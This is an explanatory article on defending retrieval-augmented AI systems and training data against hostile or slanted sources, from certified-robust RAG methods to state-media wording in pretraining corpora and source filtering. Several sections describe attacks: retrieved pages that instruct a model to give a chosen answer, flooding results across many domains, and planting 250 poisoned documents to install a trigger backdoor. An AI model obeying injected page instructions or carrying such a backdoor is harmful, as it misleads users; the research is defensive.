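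Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon they don't train their models on NewsGuard's data, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind didn't respond. Skibinski said AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources, not its ratings of American news sites. The companies may have other ways of scoring American sites, but users can't inspect them. Einarsson and colleagues suggest letting users choose, before they ask a question, which domains or kinds of source an assistant may use, an option that few mainstream systems offer.

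## What can be guaranteed when some retrieved pages are hostile?

Ratings and reliability scores are meant to identify untrustworthy publishers. Robust aggregation instead combines the retrieved pages so that a limited number of hostile ones can't move the result far, even when we don't know which ones are hostile.

The simplest robust method is the median. Suppose a system retrieves ten pages on how many people a factory fire injured. Seven honest pages give figures from 37 to 43, and three pages from the factory's owner give 4. The mean is 29.2, but the median is 38.5, and it would stay there if the owner's pages gave 0 instead. As long as fewer than half the figures are hostile, the median stays within the range of the honest ones. This protection ends when half the figures are hostile, and with six hostile pages out of ten, the median is 4.

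### From numbers to text

Paragraphs can't be sorted to find a median the way numbers can. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* with a method called RobustRAG. The language model answers the question separately from each page or small group of pages, so a hostile page can spoil only its own group's answer. The system then combines the answers.

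For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a vote. If the leading answer among the honest pages is ahead by more votes than there are hostile pages, the hostile pages can't change the winner, whatever they contain. For free text, one version extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and drops the rare ones. The model then writes the final answer using only the remaining keywords.

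With one hostile page among ten, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct answers to 71% of multiple-choice questions, using the small model Mistral-7B. For questions needing short written answers, the keyword version guaranteed 38%. These are worst-case figures, and under two actual attacks the keyword version answered 72% of the written questions correctly. With five hostile pages, the guarantee fell to zero.

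The honest pages that contain the answer must outnumber the hostile pages. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) checked Google results for three sets of questions and found the correct answer word for word in only 19% to 31% of the retrieved pages. Some of the others may have phrased it differently, but if only three of ten pages contain the answer, three hostile ones are enough for a tie.

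Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025), in *RAGPart & RAGMask*, object that RobustRAG needs many model calls and requires each useful page to answer the question on its own. They defend the retrieval stage instead. One of their methods hides parts of a page and removes any part whose absence sharply lowers the page's similarity to the question, since an attacker may have added it just to get the page retrieved. This method probably wouldn't catch a promotional article that is relevant throughout.

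### The largest set of pages without contradictions

ReliabilityRAG, the system that Shen and colleagues built, selects pages before the model writes its final answer:

1. The language model answers the question from each page separately. The system drops pages that don't contain an answer.
2. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more, the system links the two pages.
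3. The system finds the largest set of pages with no links between them. If several sets tie, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
4. The language model reads the pages in that set together and writes the answer.

Twenty pages can form about a million sets, which a computer can check in milliseconds. For 50 pages, the system draws 20 samples of two pages each, favouring higher-ranked pages, and applies the same procedure to the samples.

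If the contradiction checker never makes a mistake and fewer than half the pages are hostile, the system selects exactly the honest pages. The honest pages don't contradict each other, so they form a set without links. Any such set that includes a hostile page can't include any honest ones, so it must be smaller.

The main theorem allows for mistakes by the checker, but only if at most a fifth of the pages are hostile. With m honest pages, it requires that

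- the checker wrongly sees a contradiction between two honest pages with probability below μ/m
- it misses a contradiction between an honest and a hostile page with probability below ((1 − μ)m − 1) / ((1 + δ)em)

Here e is about 2.718, μ is a constant between 0 and ½, and δ is a small positive constant. The proof also assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent. Under these conditions, the chance of selecting any hostile page shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows.

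The theorem guarantees little for searches of ordinary size. With 20 pages, four of them hostile, and μ = ¼, it requires a checker that reports false contradictions in at most 1.6% of honest pairs and misses at most about 25% of real ones. Even then, one term in the proof's bound on the chance of failure, e^(−μ(m−1)/6), is 0.54. That term falls below 0.01 only when there are more than 110 honest pages.

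A simulation by Shen and colleagues is better evidence for small sets. They assumed that the checker reported false contradictions 5% of the time and missed 20% or 40% of real ones. The selected pages almost never included a hostile one until about three of 10 retrieved pages, or seven of 20, were hostile. The simulation treats the checker's mistakes as independent, although a publisher that finds wording the checker misjudges can use it on every page.

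In tests with real search results, Shen and colleagues replaced one of ten pages with a page of false information. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's results on news questions (percentage correct) and on writing biographies (scored out of 100 by a stronger model).

| Method | News: no attack | News: false page ranked 1st | News: false page ranked 10th | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: false page ranked 1st |
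|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 45 | 55 | 81 | 75 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 67 | 68 | 61 | 61 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80 | 79 |

ReliabilityRAG does better on biographies because the model writes from full pages instead of a list of keywords.

Preferring high-ranked pages is a weakness when an attacker's page reaches the top. Shen and colleagues also tested hostile pages that instruct the model to give a certain answer. With 50 pages and Mistral-7B, the attack succeeded on about 22% of news questions when the hostile page ranked first and 1% when it ranked last. Rank is therefore useful only if the search engine makes high positions hard for attackers to obtain.

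The selection takes time, mostly because the model has to answer from each page. With ten pages, Mistral-7B took 0.61 seconds per question instead of 0.17.

### Two defences that compare embeddings

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible group of, say, three retrieved pages and represents each group by its pages' embeddings. It then finds the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the groups, and gives the model a weighted average of that group's embeddings instead of generating an answer from each page.

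The method guarantees a maximum angle by which hostile pages can shift the chosen group's embedding. The guarantee requires more than half of all groups to contain no hostile page, which is much stricter than requiring more than half of the pages to be honest. Ten pages form 120 groups of three. One hostile page leaves 84 clean groups, but two leave only 56, which is less than half.

In the main tests, with one hostile page among eight, attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time. But the certificate limits only how far the embedding can move, so the answer can still be wrong. The limits are also loose. For Mistral-7B on one set of questions, they averaged 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, where 90 degrees means no similarity.

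RAGSentinel, by Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), measures how each page changes the internal state of a small language model that has just read the question. It subtracts the average change, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and computes the geometric median of what remains. The geometric median, a version of the median for many dimensions, is the point with the smallest total distance to all the pages. The system scores each page by its distance from that point and from its nearest neighbours, and keeps at most half of the pages.

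Quan and colleagues prove that the method keeps only honest pages if hostile pages are a minority, honest pages cluster tightly and hostile ones lie far enough away. Honest pages must be closer together as hostile pages are added, four times as close with four hostile pages in ten as with one. This may be why the protection failed in tests before hostile pages reached half. Attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time with one hostile page in ten, but false answers became more common than correct ones once there were four or more.

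### Ten pages, with three or six hostile

The table uses the factory fire example again, but now every honest page gives 40 injured and every hostile page gives 4. It assumes that the contradiction checker makes no mistakes and that RAGSentinel's conditions on distance hold.

| Method | Three hostile pages | Six hostile pages |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 29.2 | 18.4 |
| Median | 40 | 4 |
| RobustRAG, by vote | 40 | 4 |
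| ReliabilityRAG | 40 | 4 |
| PRA-RAG | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| RAGSentinel | 40 | 4 |

RobustRAG's keyword version is less secure than the vote. By default it keeps any keyword that appears in at least two of ten answers, so with three hostile pages both 40 and 4 reach the model. ReliabilityRAG's ranking only breaks ties, so it doesn't help against six hostile pages, even if the four honest ones rank highest. With five pages on each side, the side with the top-ranked page wins.

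If six of ten retrieved pages are hostile, no method can guarantee the right answer from the pages alone, because the system would receive the same text if those six were honest and the other four hostile.

A system can still do well against a hostile majority if the hostile pages have something recognisable in common. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule to ReliabilityRAG. It removes the group of pages that best combines size, similarity to each other and relevance to the question, because pages written to support one false answer tend to be unusually alike.

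They compared the methods on three sets of questions with two language models. With three hostile pages among ten, attacks on ReliabilityRAG succeeded 12% to 20% of the time. With five, they succeeded 30% to 48% of the time, and on two of the three sets, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded more often with ReliabilityRAG than with no defence. Attacks on GuardRAG succeeded at most 8% of the time with five hostile pages.

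GuardRAG can't distinguish a campaign from honest agreement. When Jiao and colleagues gave it honest pages that paraphrased each other, it removed many of them and its accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. An attacker who knew the method and varied their pages raised the attack's success rate to 23%.

### Limits per publisher

All the guarantees depend on how many of the retrieved pages are hostile, and flooding can raise that number. Suppose a publisher supplies 20% of the pages that match a question well, and the search picks ten of the matching pages at random. The publisher gets at least half the places about 3% of the time. This rises to 37% if it supplies 40% of the pages, and to 83% if it supplies 60%. The bicycle campaign appeared in 51 of the 98 references behind Wenxin's answers, which is past the limit of one half.

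A limit of one page per publisher would make the guarantees depend on the number of hostile publishers rather than hostile pages. If all six hostile pages about the fire came from the owner's website, only one would remain, and the honest pages would outnumber it four to one. The system should apply the limit before it chooses its ten pages, because otherwise it won't recover honest pages that the hostile ones pushed down to eleventh place or lower. RA-RAG, which takes one answer from each source, has the same protection. No such limit helps in a data void, because there are no honest pages to move up.

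If the owner puts the six pages on six domains, a limit per domain changes nothing. A limit per owner would work, but the system would have to know who owns each site or detect the connection between sites from copied text, timing or shared clients. It would also have to find nearly all of the owner's sites. If it linked 95% of a network of 150 sites, the seven or eight it missed would still count as separate publishers, enough to fill most of ten places.

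Choosing the right unit is also difficult. Thousands of unrelated people write on Reddit, so a limit of one page for the whole site would discard independent sources. One person could get around a limit per user by opening ten accounts. A public broadcaster and a ministry's news agency may belong to the same state but have separate editors. In these cases, a system could allow several pages but limit their combined weight, as Silver Bulletin does with pollsters that publish often.

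### Slant without contradictions

Researchers test these defences mainly with planted falsehoods, where an attacker tries to get the model to give a specific wrong answer that honest pages contradict. Slanted pages may contain no such answer. Suppose six of the ten pages about the fire correctly report 40 injured but leave out that the owner had switched off the sprinklers. ReliabilityRAG detects no contradictions, so it passes all ten pages to the model. RAGSentinel might even remove the four pages that mention the sprinklers, because they differ from the majority.

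The effect of an omission depends on the question. If someone asks whether the sprinklers were working, the six slanted pages contain no answer, so ReliabilityRAG drops them. But if someone just asks what happened in the fire, most of the text the model reads doesn't mention the sprinklers.

A search for contradictions can also fail when honest pages disagree. In the original version of the example, seven honest pages gave seven different figures from 37 to 43. A checker that treats different figures as contradictions would link every pair of these pages. The largest set of pages with no links between them would then be the owner's three, and the system would answer 4, although the median of all ten figures is 38.5. The system could avoid this by treating close figures as agreement, or by taking a median whenever the answer is a number.

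When a question has several defensible answers, choosing one consistent set of pages hides the other answers from the user. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a system could look for several large sets and summarise each one. That would suit a border dispute better than reporting only the side with more pages.

Poll averagers can limit the effect of outliers and volume with a median or a cap on weight, but they correct lean separately, with house effects. In the three-pollster example, the median is 44 with one poll from each pollster, but it jumps to 50 if pollster C publishes three, a bigger false swing than in the mean. Counting each pollster once keeps the median at 44. But if most pollsters lean the same way, the median does too, however few polls each one publishes.

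## What does slanted publishing do to a model trained on the web?

A system that fetches pages to answer a question can count and limit the pages from each publisher. It can't do that with pretraining text, which remains only as small changes to the model's weights. If official wording makes up much of the pretraining text on a subject, the model may lean the same way before it retrieves any pages.

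The fullest evidence comes from six studies by Waight and colleagues, five of them about Chinese state media. In one, they changed a model's training data and measured the effect. In the others, they looked for state wording in training data and for signs that commercial models had learned from it.

### Official wording on unofficial websites

Waight and colleagues searched the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset built from web crawls, for text that Chinese authorities had written or selected. They looked for five-word sequences shared with 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and with 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. For pairs just above their threshold for a match, two research assistants saw signs of copying in 86% and 95% of cases.

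About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. The rate was about the same among documents that mentioned football or the weather, but it was between 3% and 24% among those that named political leaders or institutions, depending on the name. A government can therefore supply a small part of a corpus but a larger share of the documents about itself.

The paper describes 1.64% as about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That ratio compares documents anywhere on the web that contain official wording with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When Waight and colleagues searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, 0.13% of documents matched, which makes the ratio about 12.

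Only 12.2% of the matching documents were on known Chinese government or news sites, although the list of sites was probably incomplete. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotech company, a machinery maker and a site for reading novels. Most of the matching pages shared passages with an official text and weren't full reprints. Waight and colleagues think the main reason is that standard official phrases have spread across the Chinese internet. The 1.64% therefore measures how far official wording has spread rather than the number of propaganda articles.

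Counting by website gives a much lower figure. Li and colleagues counted only pages on state outlets' own sites and found that these made up 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb. The two datasets differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a filter that removed state outlets' domains would probably miss most of the official wording.

### Small languages and blocked crawlers

State outlets' own sites matter more in languages with little other web text. The last column below multiplies the first two to give the share of all pages that came from outlets where the government controls the editorial line.

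| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled outlets, share of state media pages | Controlled outlets, share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 5.2% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% | 4.4% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 0.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |

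The Uyghur, Turkmen and Belarusian figures in the last column are lower bounds, because most of the remaining state media pages came from outlets without a label. The table also combines the outlets of all governments, so it doesn't show that a single state's view dominates any of these languages.

State media supply well under 1% of English pages, but the mix has changed since independent state outlets began blocking crawlers. Controlled outlets supplied about 70% of English state media pages in late 2023, about 80% through most of 2024 and 93% by mid-2025. For every 100 pages from controlled outlets, the number from independent ones fell from roughly 40 to about 6. Li and colleagues infer the blocking from the page counts, and their data don't cover private newspapers, many of which also have reasons to keep crawlers out.

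An outlet that stays open to crawlers can also add another copy of the same article with each crawl, while one that blocks them stops adding copies. FineWeb's developers remove duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on fully deduplicated text performed worse. The 79 million English state media articles come from 21 million distinct web addresses, so the average page appears almost four times.

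Some governments also publish far more in English than their rivals. In the part of the dataset that Li and colleagues used to compare Russia and Ukraine, Russian-controlled outlets had 215,984 distinct English articles and Ukrainian ones 4,066, a ratio of 53 to 1. In the two countries' own languages the ratio was less than 2 to 1. A model trained on this material would get most of its English text about Crimea from outlets that say the peninsula "rejoined Russia". The comparison leaves out independent and private media, so the imbalance across all English news is certainly smaller.

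### Changing the training data

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model's answers by giving extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, a small open-weight model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained three copies, each on a different Chinese corpus. The first was scripted news. The second was unscripted news from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted articles by topic, year and length. The third was general web text of similar length, from which they had removed documents that resembled official texts.

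They saved a version of each model after every 6,400 training examples, trained each version to follow instructions in English, and asked each one 144 questions about China. They then used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer from the original model, which had received only the instruction training.

After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the answers in Chinese were more favourable almost 80% of the time. A rate of 50% would mean no change. The other two corpora also made answers more favourable, but by less. The answers to one question illustrate the difference:

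| Extra training | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" after 64,000 examples |
|---|---|
| None | Yes, the central government holds power |
| General web text | Yes, under the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, the system is a hybrid |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democratic country |

The matched news corpus is the most useful comparison, because it shows that the scripts had an effect beyond that of training on Chinese news about similar subjects. The result for general web text is harder to interpret, because Chinese writers may describe their country more favourably for reasons unrelated to the state, or censorship may have removed critical pages before anyone collected the data.

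The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread to languages that share some of its characters. It was large for prompts in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller for Korean. Answers in English also became somewhat more favourable. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results.

Of the six studies, only this one shows training text causing a change in a model's answers, but the effect is larger than the same number of articles would have in ordinary pretraining. The scripted articles made up all of the extra training, and models tend to retain the most from the text they are trained on last. In a commercial model's training data, those articles would be scattered among billions of other pages. The effect also shrank when the researchers did the instruction training in Chinese instead of English.

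### Signs in commercial models

Companies don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether commercial models could complete phrases typical of the state texts. They gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each of 2,000 twenty-word phrases, half typical of the state texts and half typical of other Chinese web pages. The models reproduced the rest almost exactly for 3% to 10% of the state phrases, at least as often as they did for the others.

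The models' training data almost certainly contained the official phrases, because the endings would have been hard to guess otherwise. In a large sample of web text, only 6% of the openings of official phrases always led to the same ending, compared with 44% for ordinary phrases. However, the models could have learned a widespread slogan from text other than state newspapers.

Models draw more heavily on text in the language of the question, so if Chinese state media had influenced a model, its answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this next by asking GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages, then translating the answers so that the judges couldn't tell which language each had come from. Nine research assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China and 52.8%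 of the time, close to chance, for other questions.

With a language model as the judge, the figure for China ranged from 69% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88% for Claude 3 Opus. The pattern also held for questions that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites. In one sample, half of the political requests to ChatGPT were for a piece of writing, often a school essay or work document, so other people may read the slanted text too.

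These comparisons show that the language of a question affects the answer, but not why. Chinese text with no link to the state may be more favourable to China, and companies may train their models differently in each language. The measure is also relative, so a gap could arise partly because English-language sources are unusually critical.

### The 37-country audit

To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. They asked four models about each country's leaders, institutions and political system, in that language and in English. They compared the results with each country's press freedom score from Reporters Without Borders, a group that campaigns for journalists.

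Where the press was less free, the models' answers in the local language were more favourable to the government than their answers in English. In the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or those in the local language were slightly more critical. The relationship held with other measures of press freedom and, for most models, with Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language instead of English.

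The audit is correlational, and countries with a controlled press also differ in wealth, in how much text they put online and in how safe their citizens feel criticising the government in public. Only ten of the 37 countries fall into the two lowest categories for press freedom. When the researchers asked about the United States or China in the same 37 languages, they mostly didn't find the same relationship, which is evidence against the idea that some languages produce friendlier answers in general. However, languages from countries with a less free press did produce somewhat warmer answers about China.

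The models in these audits date from 2023 and 2024. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the phrase test, the language comparison and the country audit on models current in 2026. Every model still described Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers in the local language was −0.89. The new models also completed official phrases far more often than the old ones. Larger models memorise more text of every kind, so ordinary web phrases are a better comparison, and the new models completed official phrases at least as often as those.

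The repeat makes it unlikely that the pattern was a quirk of older models. It doesn't add evidence about causes, because it didn't include a new training experiment.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China of nine models in both languages. Developers in China must follow Chinese rules as well as choose training data, so this result doesn't show how much of the effect comes from state media and how much from direct control of the model.

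### Retrieving from rival governments

Retrieval can add to whatever slant a model has learned. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions in which the model had to choose between the countries claiming a disputed territory. They asked the questions, which covered 251 territories, in English and in the claimants' languages, and varied which state media the models could search.

One of their measures compares answers in the language of the country that controls a territory with answers in the other claimants' languages:

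gap = (C − O) / O

C is how often answers in the controlling country's language agree with Wikipedia about whom the territory belongs to, and O is the same rate for the other claimants' languages. If C is 80% and O is 40%, the gap is 100%.

When retrieval was limited to articles from the country whose language the question was in, the models' answers diverged. The gap was largest when those articles were in English, and it exceeded 100% for two of the four models. English-language state media are mainly for foreign readers and may promote their country's position more strongly. Or models may adopt a slant more readily from English text. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

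Pooling the state media of all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages and reduced the gap for every model. But it produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia, which Li and colleagues use as their measure of factual accuracy. Across all methods of retrieving from state media, agreement fell in eight of 16 tests, rose in two and barely changed in six. Retrieving from Wikipedia raised agreement in seven of eight tests, as expected, since Wikipedia also supplies the answers counted as correct.

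Consistency across languages doesn't show that a model is accurate, since it could give the same wrong answer in every language. Rival slants cancel only if they are about equally strong and the model gives them equal weight, just as pollsters' house effects cancel in an average only if they happen to add up to zero. Wikipedia is also an imperfect reference point for territorial disputes, where the claimants disagree about what would count as a correct answer.

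The four models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Command-R and Llama 3.1 8B, all from 2024. Newer models may handle conflicting claims better, so the direction of these effects is more informative than their size.

### A fixed number of documents or a share of the text?

To change a model's view of a subject, a government might need to supply a large share of the text about it, or only a small number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a small number is enough for one kind of manipulation. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and hid 100, 250 or 500 altered documents in the training data. Each altered document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

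With 250 altered documents in the training text, models of every size learned to write gibberish whenever they saw the trigger, and otherwise behaved normally. With 100, the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the attack didn't require more altered documents. For that model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

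Souly and colleagues got similar results with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. This effect slowly weakened when training continued on clean text. They didn't test whether either effect would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

The trigger appeared in no other document, so nothing in the clean data contradicted what the model learned about it. Millions of pages discuss the Chinese government, and training on each one moves the model's predictions toward that page's wording. The result therefore doesn't mean that 250 articles could change what a model writes about the Chinese government.

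Suppose a model learned to continue a phrase in exact proportion to what followed it in training, and a publisher planted 250 documents:

| Subject of the planted documents | Other documents on it | Planted share |
|---|---|---|
| A made-up trigger phrase | 0 | 100% |
| An obscure claim | 50 | 83% |
| A minor public figure | 10,000 | 2.4% |
| A major government | 1,000,000 | 0.025% |

Real models also generalise from related text, so the shares are only a rough guide. But they show that the same number of documents can be enough for a trigger and negligible for a widely discussed subject. An invented story like those the Pravda network publishes would be near the top of the table, and the war in Ukraine near the bottom. A new brand would also start near the top, because at first its owner writes almost everything about it.

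No experiment has tested the middle of this range in pretraining. In the closest result Souly and colleagues cite, from a later stage of training, as few as 100 altered examples gave chosen words or phrases a negative tone. Datasets at that stage are much smaller, and outsiders usually have less access to them.

Some evidence suggests that models' broad opinions follow the balance of their training data. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled the English training data of three families of open models. They measured how often documents supported or opposed eight political positions, such as more social welfare or stricter migration rules, and compared this with the models' answers. The correlation averaged 0.88. In the one family whose later training data were also public, it was already above 0.9 before that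 training began.

Each of those correlations is based on only eight issues. The pretraining datasets were also so similar (average correlation 0.96) that a model's views would probably have matched another model's data almost as well. Ceron and colleagues therefore can't show that a different mix of documents would have produced different opinions. Waight and colleagues' training experiment is better evidence of causation, but the scripted articles made up all of the extra training data, so it doesn't show how small a share would have an effect.

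If a campaign's influence depends on its share of the pages, the same campaign would have far more influence in a small language than in English. FineWeb contains about 166,000 Uyghur pages. Another 250 would be about one in 660 of them, and a much larger share of the pages on any one political subject. In the latest English crawl that Li and colleagues examined, 250 pages would be about one in 800,000.

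## Can training data be filtered or weighted by source?

Developers discard most of the pages a crawler collects and decide how often to train the model on the rest. They could therefore exclude a publisher or limit its share of the training text, much as poll averagers exclude some pollsters and limit the weight of others.

Training on unfiltered text probably won't remove a consistent lean. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with the correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that just reproduced what it had read would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, the model gave it 49%, so it didn't favour the correct solution. The smaller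 models didn't favour it in either case, and the 86-million-parameter model did partly discount one other false rule. Maths problems also differ greatly from political text. But the main result resembles poll averaging, which tends to cancel random errors but not a shared lean.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found pretraining "surprisingly resilient" to unfiltered text. That finding may not apply to propaganda, which, unlike ordinary junk pages, can consistently push a model in one direction.

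### Removing copies

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is the closest counterpart to counting each pollster only once in a polling average. *TildeOpen LLM* describes how the Latvian company Tilde did this for its model. The developers found exact matches by comparing lines of text, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They looked for near-duplicates by splitting each paragraph into overlapping five-word sequences. They treated a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its sequences had already appeared, and a document as a duplicate if more than half of its paragraphs were duplicates.

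Light editing defeats this rule. A paragraph of 100 words has 96 five-word sequences, and changing one word in the middle breaks five of them. Changing ten widely spaced words breaks 50 sequences and leaves 46 of the 96 (48%) intact, so the paragraph passes as new.

Translated copies also get through. When Tilde's developers tested what their model had memorised, they found one Estonian medical text still in the data three times in Estonian, twice in translation collections and again in other languages. This is a large gap because the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages.

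Tilde had too much English text to run the near-duplicate check on it, so it relied on whatever deduplication the original datasets' developers had done. FineWeb also still contains copies from repeated crawls.

Deduplication works against plain reprints. *Reading the News* (2026) describes a collection of 21.7 million Swedish articles from Bonnier News, whose publications often run each other's stories. Removing the copies makes each story count once. But if a ministry publishes 10,000 different articles, they all stay in the training data, because deduplication doesn't limit how many articles one publisher can contribute.

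### What quality filters measure

Developers also remove pages they consider low in quality. Simple rules drop pages with too few words or too many digits. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) lists more elaborate methods, such as asking a language model to judge each page or using the links between pages. Another common measure is perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), perplexity filters keep text that resembles what the filtering model was trained on.

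The FineWeb-Edu dataset contains web pages that scored about 3 or higher for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. To score pages, its developers had Llama 3 rate more than 400,000 of them, then trained a simpler program to imitate the ratings.

None of these methods measures slant. Using them to judge sources is like grading pollsters on how professional their reports look. A state news agency has trained editors, so it will often score better than an honest blog.

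A strict filter can increase a strategic source's share of the training data if that source's pages pass more often than others. DCLM-Baseline, a widely used dataset, keeps 2.1% of the text its developers started with. Suppose a state news agency supplies 1% of the original pages, and a similar filter keeps 10% of its pages but 2% of everyone else's. The agency's share rises from 1% to 0.10/(0.10 + 1.98), or 4.8%.

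Models may also learn more readily from polished text. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on conflicting biographies of invented people, each written in a different style. The model favoured facts from newspaper-style text over facts from novel-style text 64% of the time, and over facts from social media posts 61% of the time. In a test of different model sizes, the preference for newspaper style over social media style was stronger in larger models.

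### How TildeOpen filtered Russian propaganda

Filtering training data by source is like excluding a pollster from a polling average. Tilde's developers believe they were the first to filter state propaganda out of a language model's training data, and *TildeOpen LLM* describes how they did it.

The developers started with a list of blocked domains, which they applied to all languages. The list included Russian state outlets under EU sanctions, the Pravda network and sites restricted by Latvia's media regulator. They treat these removals as a legal obligation and not an editorial choice.

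Tilde's developers then examined the remaining text and still found pro-Russian and anti-Ukrainian propaganda, much as Waight and colleagues had found most Chinese official wording outside official sites. The developers therefore used a topic model, which groups documents by the words that tend to occur together, to sort the Russian text into 200 clusters, and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT issues. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

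The topic filter is much cruder than excluding a pollster, and more like discarding every poll on one question from a whole country, including the honest ones. The filter could remove an exiled Russian journalist's report on the war along with the state's version. Because it selects by subject, it may not make the remaining Russian text about the war more balanced. It could still help the model overall, because a larger share of the training text about the war would then be in other languages.

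It is unknown whether the filter helped. The developers didn't test the model for political bias, and they warn that its answers may still contain Russian propaganda. They also didn't train a second model without the filter, because one training run took about 1.5 million graphics processor hours. A smaller test would take less computing time. Developers could train two small models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and ask both the same questions about Ukraine.

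### Weights and caps

Developers can also keep a publisher's pages but show them to the model less often. Mixture weights determine how often training draws on each part of a corpus. Developers can set these weights by language. Tilde, for example, repeated text in smaller languages up to about 2.5 times, which increased the Latvian text from 9.8 billion to 22.9 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

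Setting weights by publisher would resemble Silver Bulletin's practice of dividing a frequent pollster's total weight among its polls. The simplest version is a cap. Suppose a language has 100,000 pages online, and developers use at most 5,000 from any one website:

| Publisher | Pages | Share without a cap | Share with a cap | Share with a cap, if the agency uses 40 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
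| State news agency | 40,000 | 40% | 8.3% | 42.1% |
| Public broadcaster | 10,000 | 10% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| 50 small publishers with 1,000 pages each | 50,000 | 50% | 83.3% | 52.6% |

The cap works well if the agency publishes under one name. If the agency spreads its pages over 40 sites, the cap limits only the public broadcaster and so slightly increases the agency's share.

When the agency uses one site, the cap also removes 40% of the text. Showing the model each remaining page an average of 1.67 times would restore the original amount of text. This repetition would be within the limit of 2.5 times that Tilde set to keep its model from memorising documents.

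On the real web, a cap would affect a few very large sites. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that the top 0.2% of web addresses supply about 42% of the text in the DCLM data. A uniform cap would cut English Wikipedia, one of these large sites, as severely as a propaganda site of the same size. Developers could set different caps for different publishers, but they would then need to rate the publishers and defend the ratings.

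### Keeping the web address with the text

In standard pretraining, the model usually sees a document's text without its web address. Gao and colleagues tested a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", which adds the address back:

1. For the first 90% of training, the developers put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. The model practises predicting the document but not the address.
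2. For the last 10%, they leave the addresses out, so that the model also works without them.

The second step is necessary. A model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3 on ten standard tests when used without addresses, compared with 55.7 for a normally trained model. With both steps, MeCo averaged 56.7, using a third less text than normal training needed to reach the same score.

Users can also steer the model by starting a prompt with a web address. When the researchers put the address of the trivia site factmonster.com before common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9% correctly, compared with 53.6% for the address of the message board 4chan. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's writing less toxic.

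Replacing each web address with a random code worked just as well in training. Apparently, it helps to label which documents came from the same site, even if the label doesn't describe the site. A poll averager likewise needs to know which polls came from the same pollster to estimate house effects. But Gao and colleagues measured general ability and toxicity, not political slant.

Later work found less consistent gains. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, also found that adding addresses sped up training, but the model did better only when the prompt included worked examples. They couldn't reproduce MeCo's results. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with metadata can do worse on short prompts. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, found that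 detailed quality scores sped up training about as much as addresses did, but that using both didn't help further.

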